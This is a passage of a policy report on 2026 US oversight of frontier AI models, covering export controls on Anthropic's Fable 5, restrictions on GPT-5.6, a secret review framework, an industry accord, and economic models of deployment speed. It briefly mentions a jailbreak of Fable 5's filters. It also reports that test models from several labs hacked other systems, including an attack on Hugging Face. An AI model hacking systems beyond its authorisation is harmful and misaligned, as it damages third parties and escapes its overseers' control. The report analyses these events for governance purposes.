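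CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order, however, they come before release to other trusted partners. If a company gave the government 30 days and then its partners another 30, the public would get the model 60 days after the government did.

The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. That clause left officials' existing powers under other laws in place, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

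### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Kahn (2026) reported for *Fortune* that the order came from the Commerce Department and that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that night.

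Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. US rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a control can apply to a German engineer in San Francisco. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, without new legislation or public consultation. Anthropic did not identify the regulation behind the letter it received. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

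The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic could comply within hours because both models were hosted. It could not tell which users were foreign, so it had to block Americans as well. A host that checked every customer's passport could follow such an order more precisely, but its customers would have less privacy.

The directive also applied to use inside Anthropic. Most laws that regulate AI models depend at least partly on a release, but an export control can apply as soon as a foreign employee opens the model.

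Anthropic said the letter did not specify the government's security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters, but they had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. It objected that every developer's filters have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

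Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the danger. It found that older models, including a rival's model and an open-weight model from Moonshot, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one attack in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

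Officials may still have been right to act on 12 June, despite the test results. One weakness in a filter can be the first sign of a larger one, and a government can restore access to a model but cannot undo an attack on a hospital. Those are reasons for a short suspension while experts investigate, but the government should still tell the company in writing what the problem is and what would end the suspension.

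### GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable 5

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, which the company was about to release. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch ahead of its release.

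*White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report in The Information that Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff the government would approve customers one by one. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly when the preview began on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) supports the stricter account, in which the government had to approve each partner. It reports that OpenAI had briefed officials for a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had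 not expected case-by-case approval or a limit of around 20 partners.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky. It accepted the limits as the fastest way to a broad release, but argued that such a process should not become permanent because it kept the best tools from security teams, foreign partners and others.

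The evidence on GPT-5.6's abilities was mixed. Sol, the strongest version, matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI placed the model below the highest danger level in its safety policy but acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model.

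Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Officials still influenced who could use Mythos 5 in July, because Anthropic was coordinating with them on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). In practice, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, help from its engineers, and computing power.

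Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new filters and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old filters were already that strong, it is hard to see which technical fault justified 18 days of controls.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. The Amazon researchers' method would probably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale would have given officials and Anthropic a way to discuss this before 12 June.

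### The unpublished framework

In late July, outsiders still did not know how the government would review models, which ones it would cover or whether companies could really refuse (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August an official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already read a draft and sent in changes, according to Politico (cited in Fortune, 2026).

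Officials presented the final version of the AI framework to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the officials did not intend to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting could not photograph the document, so they had to work from memory.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Reviewers from several agencies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

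Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will receive, but it does little to address dangers that arise during development. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased and still being tested, so a review just before launch could have come too late to prevent the attack. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

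There is a good case for keeping the hacking test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on particular questions. This argument does not apply to deadlines, the names of the responsible offices or a right of appeal. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, notes that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not.

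Critics from different political camps objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that the public could question its decisions. In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). It had not done so by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

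The public risked losing another source of information. Gizmodo reported in June that the White House had curbed CAISI, which had tested models before release and told the public about their abilities. CAISI still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI in July.

### The exemption for open-weight models

Axios' sources also said that the framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. The exemption includes Chinese models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026). It may not last, because officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

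Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the exemption in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He argued that the framework relies on companies that want to cooperate with the US government, so it was never likely to control Moonshot's or Alibaba's models. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article, argued that closed and open models have different life cycles, and that putting both through the same checks would create paperwork without equal protection.

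Hoefer is right about Chinese developers, but American companies publish weights too and could take part. The difference in life cycles is also a reason to review open models more carefully before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing all models, including Chinese ones, and making access to the US market depend on the results. This could stop American cloud companies from hosting a model that failed, but could not stop individuals from downloading the weights abroad. The administration has considered several narrower measures against Chinese models, including making American hosts liable for security breaches and putting their developers on a trade blacklist.

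### From the framework to the accord

Companies still made some release decisions themselves. On 28 September, OpenAI held back Astra 6.1 because the model had not met safety standards in the company's own tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The next day, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

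Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it, and an independent committee of the board should oversee them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that companies should also prevent their models from hacking other systems, which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already done during tests.

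The accord therefore covers internal use better than a review just before launch does, but nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Elon Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own.

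The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold the first board reviews. Outsiders can use these deadlines to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor found problems.

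Congress may replace some of this with law. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill that had bipartisan support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. It would override only state laws that are less strict. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

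### A wider gap between internal and public models

Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, predicted that the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell would widen steadily. He had good reason to expect a wider gap, because restrictions on release do not stop a company from training its next model, but it is harder to justify the claim that the gap would widen steadily.

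Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and a review delays each release by one month. The public then gets each model a month later than it would without the review. This delay does not accumulate across models, and it grows only if reviews take longer.

METR's estimate of a two-month lead for internal models predates the June order, so it can serve as a baseline but not as a measure of the order's effect. There is clear evidence of individual delays. Customers could not use Fable 5 for 19 days, though the directive did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using it. OpenAI's ordinary customers also had to wait for GPT-5.6.

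The August framework could partly have the opposite effect and keep the gap smaller. If the reported limits on employees' access apply to the developer's own staff, as Nolan suggests, the company would lose some research use of its best model for up to a month. That loss would also give companies a strong reason not to volunteer for a review.

### An advantage for large companies

There is good evidence that large developers had more influence over the rules. Three of them edited the draft, and a small group saw the final version. Stan cites a Semafor report that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from these conversations. Some of those developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

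There is no evidence so far that this has changed the market. The restrictions affected the leading companies. Anthropic lost sales of its newest models, and OpenAI could at first sell GPT-5.6 to only a few customers. Many companies with weaker models will probably never face a review, so a smaller competitor could gain time to catch up, even though it had no say in the framework.

The advantage may be clearer among customers, because a bank on the list of trusted partners can repair its software with a new model weeks before a smaller bank can buy access. Officials have not published their criteria, so a company left off the list cannot tell whether it was too small, too foreign or out of favour.

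### Time for foreign open-weight developers

Curran estimated that Chinese models were about nine months behind American ones and argued that slower American releases would let them catch up. Thezvi replied that a two-month delay would leave a lead of about seven months. In the tests of hacking ability, the estimated lag was four to seven months, so the same delay would use up a larger share of the lead than thezvi assumed.

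Delaying an American release shortens the measured lag between American and foreign models, even if foreign developers work no faster. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached a similar score. If reviewers had held back Fable 5.1 for 30 days and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the lag would have been 34 days. American researchers would have been just as far ahead in the laboratory, though American customers would have had less time with a better model.

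Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes that many of the best open models are Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could help their developers. That is plausible, because a customer who cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one. But there is no good evidence yet that many customers switched or that Chinese research sped up. Moonshot released Kimi K3 15 days after Fable 5 returned, but it must have started training the model long before the suspension.

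Holding back a hosted model can also slow rivals that want to distil it, because they cannot collect its answers until they get access. Holding a model back could therefore help or hinder foreign developers overall.

### What officials learned and what others could no longer predict

Officials learned earlier what two developers' models could do and which organisations would use them first. They also learned that they could stop access to a hosted model in one evening. They learned little about models that companies keep in-house, and the framework gives them no information about foreign open-weight models.

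American developers found it harder to predict when they could sell a model. Before training, a company can estimate whether a model will cross the EU's computing threshold, but it cannot estimate the result of a classified American test. Under the June order, however, it can ask officials for a decision during development.

Unpredictable review times also make a launch harder to plan. If every review takes 30 days, a developer can reserve chips and prepare customers. If a review may take anything from zero to 60 days, even with the same 30-day average, the developer has to pay for idle chips or risk having too few when approval arrives.

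Even close observers could not predict the government's next decision. Shortly before the controls ended, a prediction market that thezvi cites gave a 14 percent chance that the government would lift the ban on foreigners by 30 June, and the government did lift it by then. One surprise does not prove that the estimate was bad, but a business that needed Fable 5 for a July project had little basis for deciding whether to wait or rewrite its software for another model.

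Customers outside the United States now also risk losing access because of their nationality, even when they have broken no rule and their supplier wants to serve them. Older Anthropic models stayed available throughout the suspension, so a cautious foreign company might build on the previous generation and use the newest model only for work that could continue without it. Foreign governments face the same risk. When the framework was completed in August, it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners.

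## How fast to deploy when harms are unknown: two economic models

In June 2026 US officials had to decide within days whether people could keep using Fable 5, with no agreed way to weigh its benefits against the chance that it would do serious harm. Two formal economic models of this kind of choice reach different conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a risky technology gradually, and that faster improvement sometimes calls for slower adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, concludes that society should often adopt such a technology sooner to find out whether it is harmful.

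The two models reach different conclusions mainly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, while Gans assumes that people learn by using it. Both papers analyze the choices of a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best result for society as a whole.

### When a sector should switch to AI

Acemoglu and Lensman divide the economy into sectors, such as banking and healthcare. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one. The new technology may cause a disaster, by which they mean it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. After a disaster, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one and the damage it does.

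Suppose a sector produces $100 million a year with its old technology and would produce $150 million with AI, a gain of $50 million a year. Suppose also that AI has a 20 percent chance of being the kind of technology that causes a disaster, and that if it is, the disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year. The chance of a disaster in the coming year is then about 1 percent. If half of all sectors could not switch back to the old technology, this sector has a 0.5 percent chance of having a disaster that year and being unable to switch back.

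Suppose also that a stuck sector would do damage worth twice its output, or $300 million a year. The net loss would be $150 million a year, and it would grow as AI became more capable. A yearly sum that grows at a steady rate is worth today the first year's amount divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. The discount rate measures how much less people value next year's money than this year's. With a discount rate of 5 percent and growth of 3 percent, the loss is worth $7.5 billion today (150 million ÷ 0.02). The sector would also lose the old technology, whose output grows by 1 percent a year and is worth $2.5 billion today (100 million ÷ 0.04).

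Getting stuck would therefore cost $10 billion in total, and 0.5 percent of that is $50 million, the same as the sector's gain from a year of using AI. A sector should switch now if it would do less damage and wait if it would do more.

The general rule uses these symbols:

- *Q* is the quality of the new technology divided by that of the old one (1.5 in the example).
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector (1).
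- ρ is the discount rate (5 percent).
- *g*N and *g*O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies (3 and 1 percent).
- μ is the chance that the new technology will cause a disaster at some point (0.2).
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one (0.05).
- η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back (0.5).
- *k* is the sector's damage parameter, which is its yearly damage after a disaster divided by the new technology's quality (2).

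A sector should switch when a year's gain is larger than the expected loss:

α − 1/*Q* > μλη × [(1/*Q*)/(ρ − *g*O) + (*k* − α)/(ρ − *g*N)]

Rearranging this for *k* shows that a sector should switch if its damage parameter is below a threshold, *L*:

*L* = α + (ρ − *g*N) × [(α − 1/*Q*)/(μλη) − (1/*Q*)/(ρ − *g*O)]

The threshold depends heavily on whether sectors can switch back. The table's last column assumes that sectors' damage parameters are spread evenly between 1 and 5, the range Acemoglu and Lensman use in their example.

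| Chance of being unable to switch back (η) | Threshold (*L*) | Share of sectors that should switch now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.33 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 8% |

All sectors should switch if nine in ten could switch back, even sectors that would do damage worth five times their output, but almost all should wait if none could switch back.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

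If the new technology grows by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the threshold in the example falls from 2.0 to 1.5. The sector still gains $50 million from using AI this year. But the net loss of $150 million a year after a disaster would grow faster, so its present value doubles from $7.5 billion to $15 billion (150 million ÷ 0.01). The expected cost of switching rises to $87.5 million a year, so the sector should wait. Waiting also costs relatively little, because most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology comes in the future, and the sector can still get it by switching later.

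This calculation holds *Q* at 1.5, but faster growth also widens the gap in quality between the technologies, which is a reason to switch sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this second effect can outweigh the first only in the early years. The next table shows the example over time, with η at 0.5.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that a disaster will ever come | Sectors using AI if it grows 3% a year | Sectors using AI if it grows 4% a year |
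|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 13% | 62% | 35% |
| 20 | 8% | 100% | 73% |

Adoption rises in both cases because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and because AI's advantage over the old technology keeps growing. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, where AI starts out no better than the old technology, full adoption should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. For comparison, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch.

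Those periods should not be read as forecasts, because the inputs are so uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all such values. The threshold is very sensitive to them. In the worked example, an expert who put the chance of disaster at 10 percent would calculate a threshold of 3.33 and let 58 percent of sectors switch now. An expert who put it at 40 percent would calculate a threshold of 1.33 and let 8 percent switch. A regulator can use the model to see clearly how much such a disagreement matters, but not to resolve it.

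The result about growth also depends on how large the damage is and whether it grows as the technology improves. If a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption. The same is true if damage stays constant while the technology improves, as Acemoglu and Lensman show in an appendix to the 2023 version of their paper. They argue that many of the harms people fear from AI would grow with its capabilities. This is convincing for hacking, since a model that finds more flaws can break into more systems, but less so for harm from mistakes, such as wrong medical advice, which should become rarer as models improve.

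Private companies switch too early in this model because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. If a sector would do damage worth three times its output and its companies would bear half of it, they count only 1.5 times output. That is below the threshold of 2.0, so they switch, although society would be better off if they waited. Sectors can also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies, which could profit from AI-made disinformation that was disastrous for democracy.

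### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that a society would learn about AI's dangers just as quickly if it used no AI as if it used AI everywhere. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans drops this assumption. Sam Altman of OpenAI has taken a similar view of AI's risks, saying in an interview that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn".

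Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit (*b*) of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, does damage (*d*) of 4. The chance that it is harmful (μ) is 0.3, and the discount factor (δ) is 0.9, meaning that results in the second period count for 90 percent as much as those in the first. The expected damage is 1.2 (0.3 × 4), which is more than the benefit, so a planner who could never learn anything more should never adopt AI.

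Now suppose that using AI everywhere in the first period is certain to reveal whether it is harmful, and that society can then stop. The first period has an expected loss of 0.2. The second adds an expected gain of 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7 × 1), because there is a 70 percent chance that AI has proved safe and society keeps the benefit. Adopting AI everywhere immediately therefore has an expected value of 0.43 (0.63 − 0.2), so the planner should do it despite the expected loss in the first period.

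This works as long as the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), or about 39 percent. Gans's January 2024 draft prints the denominator as *d* − δ*b*, which would give 61 percent, but the payoff in the draft's own proof leads to the plus sign. The plus sign is also consistent with a 50 percent chance of harm, at which adopting AI everywhere would lose 1 in the first period and gain 0.45 in the second, so it cannot be worthwhile. The version published in *Economic Policy*, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), keeps the general conclusion that learning from use favours faster adoption, especially when society can reverse it.

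The result also depends on use being very likely to reveal harm. If a full period of use had only a 50 percent chance of revealing it, the payoff from adopting AI everywhere would be just 0.025, because society would sometimes see no sign of harm, carry on and suffer the damage again. Some harms could easily stay hidden for a full period. A school might need years to find out that a tutoring program had left its students worse at working alone.

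### When society cannot go back

If adoption is irreversible, whatever society adopts in the first period stays in use in the second, even if it proves harmful. Adopting the technology in only part of the economy limits the damage but also reduces what people learn. In Gans's model, if AI is harmful, adopting it in 40 percent of the economy gives a 40 percent chance of discovering the harm.

With the same numbers as before, adopting a share *x* of the technology in the first period, and the rest in the second if no harm appears, pays:

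−0.18 + 0.61*x* − 0.81*x*²

The best positive adoption share is about 38 percent, which yields a payoff of about −0.07. Adopting nothing yields zero, so the planner should not adopt AI. The formula in Gans's draft gives partial adoption as the answer here, but it leaves out the comparison with adopting nothing.

The decision is close. If the chance of harm were 27 percent instead of 30, the expected damage (1.08) would still exceed the benefit, yet adopting AI in about 45 percent of the economy would yield a gain of 0.07. A slightly pessimistic planner should then accept some permanent risk to learn.

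Learning has the opposite effect on an optimist. If the chance of harm were 20 percent, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, for an expected gain of 0.38. A planner who could learn from use should start at about 69 percent adoption and hold off on the rest in case harm appears, which raises the expected gain to 0.43.

### Learning in the lab

Gans also considers the case where people can test for harm without deploying AI. Suppose one period of tests has a 50 percent chance of revealing harm if it exists. If the tests reveal no harm, the chance that AI is harmful falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent, and the expected damage falls to 0.71, which is less than the benefit. Waiting one period and then adopting AI, unless the tests reveal harm, yields 0.225. Adopting AI everywhere immediately would yield 0.025 if society could reverse it and −0.38 if it could not,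 so the planner should wait in either case.

But this assumes that using AI reveals nothing beyond what the tests reveal. If use is fully informative and society can reverse adoption, adopting AI now has a payoff of 0.43, which is better than waiting for such tests. Waiting would match that payoff only if the tests had about a 75 percent chance of revealing harm. For an irreversible technology, waiting is better if the tests have more than about a 22 percent chance of revealing harm.

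Gans summarises how adoption in the first period differs between a planner who can learn and one who cannot. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefit to exceed the damage.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

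The tests can still be useful when there is "no change" for a pessimist. The planner in the example would have rejected AI anyway, but good test results make it possible to adopt it a period later.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside it, as with drugs and building materials, and badly when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a laboratory test can't show whether students will stop trying once a chatbot can write their essays. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* applies this reasoning to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest models, and concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can use it to learn about the harms.

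Experience with recent models supports this division. Tests before release revealed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for a delay to test a model's hacking skills, but would learn little about its effect on schools by waiting. However, a single release exposes the public to both kinds of harm.

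Reducing the damage in advance also lowers the value of learning. If better computer security cut the damage in the example from 4 to 3, the payoff from adopting a reversible technology everywhere would rise from 0.43 to 0.73. But the contribution of learning to that payoff would fall from 0.81 to 0.54, because there would be less damage to avoid. A society that prepares well for harm therefore has less need to rush a release in order to discover that harm.

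### What the models imply for each route to market

Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Gans compares hosted access, open weights and internal use, so applying their models to these routes is this report's inference.

Hosted access is closest to Gans's reversible case, because the host can switch a model off and learn from the records it keeps. Even if a model is somewhat more likely to do harm than good at first, a broad hosted release could be worthwhile if the harm would show up quickly and end when access ends. Both conditions can fail. A hospital that has relied on a model for two years may be unable to go back, which moves its case from the first row of the threshold table towards the last. A rival that has distilled the model keeps what it learned even after losing access. A host's power to withdraw a model is therefore most useful soon after release, before customers have built much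 on it.

A staged release corresponds to partial adoption. In Gans's model with reversible adoption, a small first stage is never the best choice because it reveals too little to change the planner's decision. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit them. This advice better fits the case where adoption is irreversible. It also makes sense if a few users can reveal a lot, but they can only do that if they resemble the people who will use the model later, and the partners in Project Glasswing did not.

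Open-weight release is the clearest irreversible case, but the two economic models fit it imperfectly. A bank can stop using downloaded weights as easily as any other software. But nobody can stop attackers from using them, and attackers do not belong to a sector that weighs damage against output. Open-weight release also allows less learning, because no host sees how people use the AI. When release is irreversible and there is little to learn from use, both economic models favour testing first, provided that the tests are reasonably good.

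Both papers compare releasing a technology with not having it. If a rival will soon publish the weights of an equally capable model, withholding a model only delays the harm, so a mistaken release does much less additional harm than the economic models imply.

When a company uses its AI internally, only the company learns from that use, so more adoption no longer means that everyone learns more about the risks. A regulator cannot treat a year without reported incidents as evidence of safety, since the company might have had an incident that nobody outside heard about. In the table of adoption over time, the chance of disaster falls only because everyone would have noticed a disaster if one had happened.

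Acemoglu and Lensman take the technology's growth rate as given, but companies could also raise it by using AI internally to build its successors, even if no customer ever used the models. In the worked example, raising growth from 3 to 4 percent halves the share of sectors that should switch, from 25 to 12.5 percent. If damage grows with capability, faster internal research would therefore be a reason for more caution in deploying AI outside the company. The model applies only while the technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, and as growth approaches that rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

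### Companies that know more, or hope for more, than the regulator

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies ignore part of the damage, but they do not hide information or hold different beliefs from the planner. Gans's model has no companies. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds a developer that is more optimistic about its product than the rest of society and whose beliefs the regulator cannot see.

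In this model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on a limited group, called beta testing. The chance of learning how harmful the system is rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. For example, if that chance equals the square root of the share of the population using the system, a trial with 10 percent of the population has a 32 percent chance of revealing the harm, compared with 10 percent in Gans's model. Small trials are therefore much more attractive than in Gans's model.

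The developer and the planner both run trials when they are uncertain enough, but the developer's trials are too large. Each compares the value of what it would learn with the harm from exposing one more user. The developer ignores most of the harm to other people and underestimates the rest, so its ratio of value to harm is higher than the planner's. Under the square-root rule, the best trial size rises with the square of this ratio. If the developer's ratio is twice the planner's, its trial will be four times as large as it should be, unless it already covers the whole population. After the trial, the developer will also release some systems that the planner would withdraw.

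Making the developer pay for harm after it happens does not fully solve the problem, because the developer may underestimate the risk. Suppose a system would earn $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of damage. Society should expect a net loss of $5 million. But a developer that puts the chance at 2 percent expects to pay only $2 million in damages, so it releases the system. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if the regulator controls both the trial and the decision that follows, it can get the right result without knowing what the developer believes.

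They cite Project Glasswing as an example of the kind of trial their model predicts. The example only partly fits, because Anthropic's stated aim was to give defenders time to repair their software. Their model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial, so it does not cover trials with published weights.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) adds companies and researchers that choose between two competing technologies, either of which may be harmful. People can again learn about harm only through use. Gans finds that it can be better to put more research into the leading technology, even though it might be the harmful one and dividing research between the two would give society an alternative.

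To see why, suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's benefits, and that its harm, if any, is 15. After one advance the technology does more harm than good (10 − 15 = −5), but after two it is worth keeping (20 − 15 = 5). This depends on harm staying at 15 while the technology improves. If each advance also added 15 to the harm, two advances would leave society worse off by 10 (20 − 30 = −10). The choice between pressing ahead and holding back therefore depends on whether harm rises with capability, as does Acemoglu and Lensman's result about growth. Evidence on that question would be more useful to a regulator than further refinement of either model.

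### Rival states

The planner in both original models controls the whole society and has no competitors. Gans notes that real governments could learn from each other's adoption, and that this possibility tends to produce too little learning because each would prefer that others take the risk.

In the reversible example, a country could be strongly tempted to let another adopt first. Suppose two countries face the same reversible technology, and any harm stays inside the country that uses it. A country that adopts AI everywhere at once expects to gain 0.43. If it waits while the other adopts, it learns about the harms without being exposed to them, and its expected gain rises to 0.63. If both wait, neither learns anything and both get zero.

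Rivalry can reverse this. If a country would lose more than 0.2 in trade or military strength by falling one period behind, it should adopt at once, whatever the other does. If harm also crosses borders, as it would in a cyberattack, a country that waits suffers some of the damage anyway, so it has less reason to wait. Both governments could then rush to adopt a technology they would have preferred to test together.

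*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal article, argues that this is already the danger with AI. It says that each country that drops its rules to get ahead adds to a vulnerability that all countries share. It also questions whether a country that gets ahead will stay ahead. The short lag between closed and open-weight models supports that doubt, at least for released models. A lead of a few months is worth less than a lasting one, so it justifies less risk.

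Lancieri's *AI regulation* treats companies and governments as players in the same game. Companies can comply with a country's rules, evade them or leave, and they can share profits with a government that offers weaker rules. Governments that see AI as a contest with one winner may respond to each other by isolating themselves. Both articles argue in words and do not calculate a best speed of adoption. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Lian and Schaab's 2026 formal model of regulation under international competition.

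### Harm that ends the possibility of learning

In Gans's reversible case, society suffers the damage for one period, learns from it and stops, which would be impossible if the damage were human extinction. The model is also poorly suited to very large harms. Adopting AI everywhere is worthwhile only if the damage is less than about 5.4 times the benefit when the chance of harm is 30 percent, or about 189 times when it is 1 percent. Extinction would presumably be worse than losing 189 periods of AI's benefits, but the model provides no way to measure it.

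Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output, which has the same drawback. They also assume that people are neutral about risk, so a certain gain of $1 million is worth the same as a 50 percent chance of $2 million. Most people would take the certain million, because a second million improves a life less than the first.

In a 2023 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, AI raises economic growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman report that the decision to use AI in this model depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. If there is a limit, even enormous growth can justify only a modest risk of death, because people who are already rich have little left to gain. Jones's model leaves out gradual adoption and learning about the risk over time, which Acemoglu and Lensman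 set out to study.

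## Regulatory designs for an unknown trajectory

The formulas of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans require an estimate of the chance of harm, and experts who disagree about that estimate can reach opposite decisions. Governments have to write rules anyway, and the four broad positions on how to do so differ mainly in which mistake their supporters most want to avoid.

### Let deployment and markets reveal the harms

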